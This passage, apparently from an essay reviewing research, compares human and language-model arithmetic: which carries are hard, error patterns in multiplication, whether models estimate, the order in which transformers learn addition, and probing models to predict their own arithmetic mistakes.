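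People seem to have the opposite difficulty, since they find 24 + 37 (with a carry potential of 1.1) easier than 17 + 39 (1.6). If only noise near the borderline mattered, 24 + 37 should be more prone to error. But an adult who has added 4 and 7 to get 11 knows to carry the 1 because 11 has two digits, so there is no borderline to misjudge, and the hard part is adding 7 and 9 to get 16.

This is more likely to be a real difference between people and models than the missing carry effect in GPT-3.5, because it concerns which carries are hard, not whether carries are hard at all. But the people added two-digit numbers, while the models added much longer ones because they made too few mistakes on short ones. Psychologists could make the results easier to compare by giving adults a strict time limit and checking whether they forget to carry more often when a column adds up to 10 than when it adds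 up to 16.

A model that writes out its steps may have different difficulties. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy by the number of consecutive columns that pass on a carry. Some problems built to have long carry chains were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains, so neither the number of carries nor the chain length was enough to rank problems by difficulty. Perhaps the long chains were easier because they were more regular. A pupil adding 99,999 and 11,111 soon notices that every column needs the same step.

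### Wrong products of the right size

The effect of carrying is clearer in multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, using a prompt that left no room for intermediate steps. Accuracy generally fell as the number of columns requiring a carry in the written method rose from zero (as in 40 × 22) to three (as in 99 × 55). We would expect the same of people, but multiplications with many carries usually have larger digits too, so carrying may not fully explain the drop.

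The carry potential didn't predict these errors. It fitted the results for two-digit multiplications worse than a flat line would have. Bolton and colleagues suspect that errors in multiplication are too entangled for it to predict, since a model has to find several products and then add them.

Wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, were off by 1.1% on average. Its wrong digits also tended to match the right digits in being odd or even. In the tens column, 92.7% of wrong digits matched in this way, compared with 44.4% expected by chance.

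That only partly resembles the two clues people can use to reject a wrong answer, its size and whether it should be odd or even. People apply the odd-even rule to the whole product, whose parity depends only on its last digit. In the last digit, Qwen's wrong answers had the right parity 89.8% of the time, but 79.1% would be expected anyway because most products are even and the model favoured even digits. The strong effect was in the tens digit, where people have no simple rule. The pattern was much weaker in two related Qwen models and absent in the models from Meta and Google. Bolton and colleagues didn't test people on these problems.

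### Asked for an estimate

Someone leaving a 20% tip on a bill of $61 will probably work out 20% of $60 and leave $12. In *StreetMath*, Tseng, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take such shortcuts. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about shopping, discounts, taxes and tips, asking "about how much" something would cost. Each question offered the exact answer, an approximation within 20% of it, and two answers much further off.

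All five models chose or calculated the exact answer more often than they gave an approximate one, and one model did so on every question. When models gave an approximate answer, they typically worked out the exact one first and rounded it. The paper's overall totals for some models disagree with its breakdown by topic, but exact answers are more common in both.

This is compatible with the trace of Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the answer is near 92. Haiku uses that estimate within the forward pass to produce its exact answer, while *StreetMath* scored what models wrote, in answers that averaged between 86 and 263 tokens. A model could make a rough estimate within every pass and still write only exact results. Estimating saves effort for a person leaving a tip because it replaces the exact calculation, but it saves Haiku no effort because the exact path runs as well.

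Tseng and colleagues found signs of rounding inside the models they tested too. Simple programs could detect from a model's activity whether a number written in digits was within one of a multiple of 10, with at least 96.7% accuracy at the best layer. For numbers written in words, the best accuracy was between 68% and 81%. The models therefore had some of the information that a person uses to round, but they didn't use it to avoid calculating.

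The researchers conclude that models lack people's habit of saving mental effort. However, they relied on psychological theory for how people would answer and did not put the questions to anyone. A person who saw the exact price among four options, and was under no time pressure, might well choose it. The exact price is also a good answer to "about how much". A fairer test would set a time limit for people, limit models to a single token, and leave out the exact answer.

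Tseng and colleagues also found that removing many of a model's connections ruined its score on ordinary maths problems but often left its *StreetMath* score steady or even raised it. They suggest that exact and approximate arithmetic use largely separate parts of the model, which would parallel the patients who lost one and kept the other. A simpler explanation is that the damaged models may just have been guessing. A model guessing at random would pick the good approximation 25% of the time, more often than at least four of the five undamaged models did. All five had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger models.

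### Learning to add

Qiu and colleagues looked for similarities in how people and networks learn by training a single-layer transformer on five-digit sums. It learned first to add columns without a carry, then to use a carry, and last to pass a carry on through another column. Children usually encounter these steps in the same order, partly because teachers arrange it that way. The network wasn't following a syllabus, since it got random sums from the start. We would still expect this order from almost any learner, because reliably adding a carry to a column total requires being able to find the total.

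The researchers then tried what they call human strategies on multiplying five-digit numbers. Without these strategies, the network got no answers right. It got 80.2% right when it wrote out intermediate products, and 99.6% when it also wrote its answers starting with the rightmost digit. Adding layers, which the researchers liken to increasing a person's mental capacity, also helped. In division, where the long division method starts from the left, writing answers from the right cut a deeper network's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%.

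Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners, but their study took its strategies from written school arithmetic and included no pupils. Working from the right helps in multiplication because carries move to the left, as they do in a mechanical adding machine. The gains are better evidence about the structure of the task than about any likeness between transformers and human learners.

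In 1984, Jeff Shrager and Siegler developed a theory of how children choose strategies. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) rebuilds that theory as a small neural network that learns to count and to add numbers from 1 to 5. When the network isn't confident of an answer, it counts on simulated fingers and learns from the result.

Early in training, the network's answers to 3 + 4 included 3 and 4, which repeat a number from the question; 5, which comes next when counting "three, four"; and 6 and 8, which come from miscounting. The network used finger-counting more as its counting improved, then gradually stopped as it came to remember the sums. According to the theory, children learn the same way. However, Rahman and Shrager built the choice between remembering and counting into the network, so their results show that a network can learn this way if designed to, but provide little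 evidence about whether a language model does.

A language model might at least have the information needed to make such a choice. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit sums to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Using the model's activity just before it answered, simple programs could predict with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right. They could also often recover the correct digit when the model was about to write a wrong one.

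The programs used to read the answer from the model might have been doing the sums themselves, so the researchers checked an early layer. From that layer, programs could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly but not yet the answer. Information about the answer therefore seems to build up in the model as it calculates.

A child who doubts an answer can count on their fingers, and an adult can add the numbers again, but Gemma wrote its wrong answers anyway. Sun and colleagues used their programs to flag doubtful steps in written solutions and asked the model to redo them. It corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong.
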